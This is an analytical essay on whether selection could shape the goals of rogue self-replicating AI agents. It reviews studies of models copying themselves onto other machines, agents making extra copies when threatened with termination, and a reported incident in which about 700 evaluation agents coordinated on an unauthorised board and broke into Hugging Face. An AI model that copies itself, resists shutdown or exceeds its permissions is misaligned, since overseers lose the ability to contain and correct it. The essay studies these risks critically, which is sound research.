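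*Correlations in fertility across generations* (Kolk, Cownden and Enquist, 2014) models both effects. In the model, people acquire lifestyles from their parents and from the rest of society, and these lifestyles affect how many children they have. The correlation between parents' and children's fertility makes fertility rise over time. But fertility can stay low if new lifestyles keep appearing rapidly, because people adopt them faster than selection can favour the old ones that led to large families.

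Collins and Page (2019) argue more firmly for a rebound in *The heritability of fertility makes world population stabilization unlikely in the foreseeable future*. United Nations forecasts had assumed that fertility in countries that already have small families would tend towards a long-term average. They replaced this assumption with heritable fertility, and projected rising fertility and a larger world population than the UN had forecast.

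This result depends on inheritance staying strong enough while society changes. Heritability estimates describe one population at one time, and the traits that led to large families before contraception may not do so now. Fertility has also continued to fall in many rich countries since 2019. That doesn't refute a model of change over several generations, but so far the new ways of life seem to be having a larger effect than selection.

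*On Evolved Values* (2021) concludes that someone who gives reproduction less weight than others do can reasonably pursue their current values, but has to accept that tendencies like theirs will make up a shrinking share of future behaviour. A lineage of record-keepers that preferred to look after the records immediately would be making the same choice.

Rogue agents could go through this decline much faster than people, because an agent's copy may inherit its parent's whole instruction file, while a human child gets many of its aims from schools, friends and the wider culture. In the couples example, if people inherited family size exactly and chose partners from families like their own, the average would rise from 2 to 2.5 in one generation and to 2.8 in the next. With exact inheritance, new ways of life could do little to hold fertility down. Agents that regularly borrowed text from one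 another or switched to new models would be more like people in this respect, and selection would shape their goals less reliably.

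## What experiments with current AI agents show

Natural selection can reshape the goals of rogue agents only if the agents can copy themselves, do so without instructions, differ in how they do it, and pass those differences on. By October 2026, experiments had produced a lot of evidence about whether agents can copy themselves, ambiguous evidence about whether they tend to do so without instructions, and very little evidence about what happens over several generations.

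### Ability to copy

In 2025, Black and colleagues tested five leading models on separate parts of self-replication. The models succeeded at many of these, but the researchers concluded that none posed a credible threat of self-replication. *Language Models Can Autonomously Hack and Self-Replicate*, a May 2026 report by the research group Palisade Research, describes more than 1,000 runs that combined the parts, against easy targets without defences. A run counted as a success if the newly installed model answered requests.

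| Model doing the copying | Successes, leaving out refusals | Successes in all runs |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 29 of 36 (81%) | 29 of 40 (73%) |
| GPT-5.4 | 12 of 36 (33%) | 12 of 82 (15%) |
| Qwen3.6-27B | 16 of 48 (33%) | 16 of 59 (27%) |
| Qwen3.5-122B | 9 of 47 (19%) | 9 of 124 (7%) |
| Claude Opus 4 | 2 of 36 (6%) | 2 of 36 (6%) |
| GPT-5 | 0 of 47 | 0 of 50 |

Only the Qwen models replicated themselves. The Claude and GPT agents had no access to their own weights, so they installed Qwen3.5-122B, whose weights are public. Claude Opus 4.6 had the highest success rate, 81%, but an agent it set up would run on Qwen3.5-122B and therefore succeed at that model's rate of 19%.

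A success rate of 19% wouldn't sustain a lineage in which each copy made one attempt and then stopped, because fitness would be 0.19. Each copy would need at least six attempts for the lineage to grow. When copies of Qwen3.5-122B tried to make further copies on different targets, the rate fell to 9% for the second copy in a chain and 6% for the third. At 6%, each copy would need at least 17 attempts. The tests didn't measure how many attempts a copy could make before somebody stopped it.

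Chains of copies are still possible. In a separate run, Qwen3.6-27B started from a single prompt and took 2 hours and 41 minutes to produce a chain of three copies on machines in three countries. Nobody intervened until the researchers ended the run.

Another prototype, from June 2026, runs AI models on the computers it has taken over and uses them to work out how to spread further. In his newsletter *Import AI*, Jack Clark attributes it to researchers at the University of Toronto, the Vector Institute, the University of Cambridge and ServiceNow. Such a program doesn't depend on a model provider, so its copies don't share the risk that a provider will cut them off.

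In their post of 12 October 2026, Zhou and Freeman asked whether replicators could run on cheap household devices. GLM-5.2 was far too large for the devices, so it ran on a separate server and installed a much smaller model, Llama 3.1 8B, on them. It reached all eight emulated devices in four of five trials and seven in the other. According to Tom's Hardware, no other open-weight model in the tests completed the sequence without GLM-5.2's help. Because GLM-5.2 installed a different model, the trials didn't show a model copying itself. The researchers also left out the step of gaining access, as iXBT's *Anthropic предупреждает* (2026) notes.

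Zhou and Freeman project that models with 30 billion parameters or fewer will match GLM-5.2's performance by the end of 2026 if such models keep improving at their past rate. Their predicted doubling time of days rests on estimates, reported by Tom's Hardware, that setup alone for a new copy on the television boxes would take a 9-billion-parameter model 28 to 51 hours and a 26-billion-parameter model 71 to 150 hours.

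Cybernews' *Self-replicating AI models could soon usurp your fridge, Anthropic warns* quotes the researchers' distinction between a slow replicator, a "digital slime mold" spread across poorly protected devices, and a powerful model that quickly takes over data centres. Replication speed affects selection as well as containment. In an earlier example, copiers needed 401 generations to catch up with the record-keepers, which would take more than three years at three days per generation. Fast replicators might need much less time, although nobody has measured how fast they would be.

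Ciaran Martin, a former head of Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, called Anthropic's post an interesting technical paper but saw more than a hint of "vendor exaggeration" in it. In Global News' *Rogue AI models could self-replicate in your smart ovens or TVs*, he says that running a small model on cheap televisions "does not a security crisis make". This is a fair judgement of what the experiments achieved, because no model small enough for the devices completed the sequence. It is a weaker objection to the projection, which is about models that don't exist yet. In Geo News' *Anthropic warns rogue AI could hijack internet, become impossible to shut down* (2026), Jessica Ji, an analyst at Georgetown University, considers it reasonable to think about the scenario but says that nobody knows how likely it is.

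### Inclination to copy

Palisade told the agents to copy, so the successes are no evidence about whether a model would do it unasked. The refusals are a little more informative. GPT-5.4 refused in 56% of its runs and Qwen3.5-122B in 62%. But Palisade also asked the agents to break into a machine, and they may have refused because of the break-in rather than the copying.

Zhang, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *Dive into the Agent Matrix*, gave 21 models jobs in which copying was useful but not mentioned in the instructions. The first job was to keep an online service running properly as demand rose. Two extra instances were enough. Claude Sonnet 4 made exactly two in each of its ten trials, while Qwen2.5-72B made too many every time, 66 in all. Both models completed the job in all ten trials, so success rates alone would not have shown the difference.

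Making too many instances is weak evidence that an agent wants to multiply. Adding instances is the usual fix for an overloaded service, and the instructions set no limit. Two Qwen3 models made too many less often when they reasoned before acting, one in five trials instead of seven and the other in eight instead of ten. These differences are small enough to be due to chance. If they are real, they suggest that the excess was a mistake, because an agent that wanted many copies should get better at making them when it reasons.

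In the second job, an outside process kept removing instances of the service to save resources, and the agent itself ran as one of them. Some models now made too many instances far more often, and others far less often:

| Model | Trials with too many instances, rising demand | Trials with too many instances, threat of termination |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 0 of 10 | 9 of 10 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 0 of 10 | 7 of 10 |
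| DeepSeek-V3 | 1 of 10 | 8 of 10 |
| GPT-4o | 1 of 10 | 6 of 10 |
| o4-mini | 6 of 10 | 3 of 10 |
| Qwen3-32B, without reasoning | 10 of 10 | 4 of 10 |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 10 of 10 | 0 of 10 |

The study's main text reports results for thirteen models, counting a model with and without reasoning as two. Excess copying rose in five, fell in seven and stayed at zero in one.

The assigned task is a simpler explanation for the rises than Zhang and colleagues' interpretation, that threats to a model's core objective can trigger aggressive copying. The instructions made keeping the service continuously available the agent's "primary mission" and required it to act if the number of instances fell, so even an agent with no interest in its own survival would have made copies. The count may also overstate the excess because it includes every instance an agent creates, even replacements for instances the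 outside process has just removed.

A further comparison isolates the threat better. Zhang and colleagues went back to the first job and forbade the agents to use any of the cluster's resources. They then kept this ban and added a warning that an agent that failed would be shut down and replaced. The number of trials in which each model copied was:

| Model | No ban | Ban | Ban and shutdown warning |
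|---|---|---|---|
| o4-mini | 9 of 10 | 2 of 10 | 3 of 10 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 10 of 10 | 0 of 10 | 0 of 10 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 10 of 10 | 10 of 10 | 10 of 10 |
| Qwen3-32B, without reasoning | 10 of 10 | 9 of 10 | 9 of 10 |

The warning changed the frequency of copying in only one of the four models, and by a single trial. The researchers would have needed about 290 trials in each condition for an 80% chance of detecting a real increase from 20% to 30%. The ban had a much clearer effect on two of the models. Zhang and colleagues write that the Claude models complied with the ban perfectly, but according to their figures Claude Sonnet 4 copied in every trial, though never more than the job required.

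*Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice*, the February 2026 follow-up, tests thirteen newer models, including GPT-5.2 and Claude Sonnet 4.5. This is useful because several models in the 2025 study were already old. The follow-up also adds a scenario in which the threat of termination persists, to look for "survival-driven behaviors". But a threat alone can't show whether an agent copies itself because it has a drive to survive or because its job requires it to keep running. The clearest control would be to threaten an agent with termination while an equally good replacement stands ready to take over its work, so that the job wouldn't explain any copying.

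Even that result could be role-play, because a prompt about termination might lead a model to continue a familiar story about a computer that tries to escape being switched off. Whether a copy exists because of a story or a goal matters little for predicting what happens next, but it matters more over the long run. An agent playing a part may stop when the prompt no longer resembles the story, whereas one with a lasting goal would keep looking for ways to achieve it.

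### Choice of a reproductive strategy

Atsushi Masumori and Takashi Ikegami came closer to testing strategy in *Do Large Language Model Agents Exhibit a Survival Instinct?* (2025). They placed agents in a simulated world where acting used energy and agents that ran out of it died. Agents could gather resources, share them, attack one another or reproduce. The agents reproduced when resources were plentiful, though they had not been told to. Many also abandoned an assigned task when it required crossing deadly terrain.

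In this experiment, the agents chose when to reproduce, which the other experiments hardly allowed. But reproducing when resources are plentiful doesn't require forecasting. Many animals do it, and a simple rule like "copy when energy is high" would produce the same result.

Role-play is also a stronger alternative explanation here than in the tests with computer services. A world of energy, death and offspring resembles many games and ecology textbooks, so the models may have imitated the behavior usually described in them. Researchers could help test this by presenting the same choices as a firm's decisions about when to open new branches. If the models were working out the consequences, they should make the same choices under either description.

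### Inherited change across generations

Zhou and Freeman's project also included an experiment on inheritance, in which instances of Qwen3.5-9B left their successors notes on what had worked and what had failed. iXBT describes this as simulated evolution. The success rate rose from 45% in the first generation to 84% by the fifth, according to Digital Trends' *Anthropic warns of imminent self-replicating AI*.

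An improvement of this size could decide whether a lineage survives. If each agent attempts two copies and then stops, a 45% success rate gives a fitness of 0.9, and a population of 1,000 shrinks to about 350 in ten generations. An 84% success rate gives a fitness of 1.68, and the population grows about 180-fold in the same time. These figures assume that the same rates apply to the whole copying sequence, which the 9-billion-parameter model couldn't complete.

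The rise in performance is good evidence that language-model agents can pass on useful lessons in writing. It could happen without selection. If every instance had one successor, no lineage could grow relative to another, and the transmission term of the Price equation would account for the whole improvement. The rise also doesn't show that the agents chose a reproductive strategy, since they got better at a task people had set and didn't decide when to copy or how much to hold back.

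Researchers could test how much of the improvement depended on descent by giving some successors their own parent's notes and others the notes of a random instance from the parent's generation. If both groups improved equally, the agents would be learning from shared advice, and differences between lineages would soon disappear. If successors with their own parent's notes kept doing better when that parent had done well, selection would have inherited differences to act on.

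### The Hugging Face incident

Reproduction does not explain the largest known case of agents acting together without permission. In July 2026, agents that OpenAI was running in a cybersecurity evaluation broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (August 2026) reports that about 1,200 agents, which were supposed to be isolated from one another, exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on an unauthorised board. About 700 of them joined the attack.

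METR judged that the agents were mainly trying to understand how the evaluation's scoring worked, not to steal the answers. If so, their goal was tied to the assigned task, like that of the errand agent described earlier. Their behaviour still wasn't harmless, because they went far beyond anything they had permission to do. The same motive might have led them to copy themselves if they had expected more copies to improve their score.

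The incident also makes agreements among rogue planners more plausible, because hundreds of instances shared information and worked towards one end without a person organising them. But about 500 agents on the board didn't take part. Anyone who had predicted that every instance would make the same decision, or that isolated agents would stay isolated, would have been badly wrong.

Digital Trends compares the notes that agents left for one another in the Hugging Face case with the inherited notes in Anthropic's experiment. In both cases, one agent's discovery helps another. But the Hugging Face notes passed between agents that already existed, and METR's explanation doesn't require some agents to have left more descendants than others.

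### Whether any study shows planning over generations or selection

None of these studies shows selection among rogue copies. In Palisade's chain, copies made further copies, but each received the same weights and prompt, so there were no inherited differences to select. In Anthropic's experiment with notes, inherited differences could arise, but the improvement doesn't show that better notes led to more successors. Strictly speaking, no laboratory experiment could show selection among rogue copies, because researchers authorise the copies they study, but one could show selection among agents under similar conditions.

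Experiments have not shown agents planning over generations either. A parent in Palisade's chain passed on the prompt as part of its assigned job. An instance of Qwen3.5-9B helped its successors by writing notes, but it had been instructed to write them. To show planning, an agent would have to give something up for descendants it would never meet, acting on its own expectation of a particular future rather than on instructions.

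### An experiment that would separate them

Researchers could look for this without letting any agent make a real copy. A program would track units and copies in a simulated world, and language models would choose each agent's actions. Each agent would run for one week and could either use all its units to make copies or put one unit into a store for its lineage. The store would protect the lineage from a crackdown in the sixth week, but only if five successive generations had each contributed. Agents that contributed would make fewer copies and would no longer be running when the store became useful.

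The agents start with different instructions about saving, which their copies inherit along with any edits. The researchers vary two things separately. In half the populations, the notes contain a forecast of the crackdown. In half of the populations with the forecast and half of those without it, the program gives each agent exactly one successor, however many copies it has earned, so that selection can't act. The agents don't know which rule applies.

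Suppose these shares of agents contribute in the fifth generation (the figures are invented):

| How the program assigns successors | With the forecast | Without the forecast |
|---|---|---|
| One to each agent | 60% | 20% |
| According to surviving copies | 50% | 10% |

The forecast raises the share by 40 percentage points under either rule, and selection lowers it by 10 points with or without a forecast. We would expect this pattern if the agents plan for their descendants while selection favours those that don't. If the forecast made no difference and the share fell only in the bottom row, that would indicate selection without planning.

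The forecast might also work by triggering a habit of preparing for trouble. To check this, the researchers could forecast a danger that the store can't protect against. A planner would stop contributing to the store, while an agent with the habit would keep contributing. They could also repeat the crackdown until lineages evolved a rule for it, then apply the novel-situation test described earlier.

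The assigned goal needs the same care, because agents told to leave as many descendants as possible could show that they can plan over generations, but not that they would choose to. Other agents should therefore receive a goal that never mentions copying, such as looking after a set of records for a year. Some should instead receive a job that ends within the week, so that they have no reason to contribute. If these agents contributed as often as the record-keepers, the cause would more likely be the wording of the simulated world than the agents' goals.

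The experiment would need many populations. Agents in the same population share ancestors and live through the same events, so their results aren't independent. If 50% of populations with a forecast survived the crackdown and 30% of those without one did, researchers would need about 93 populations in each group for an 80% chance of detecting the difference.
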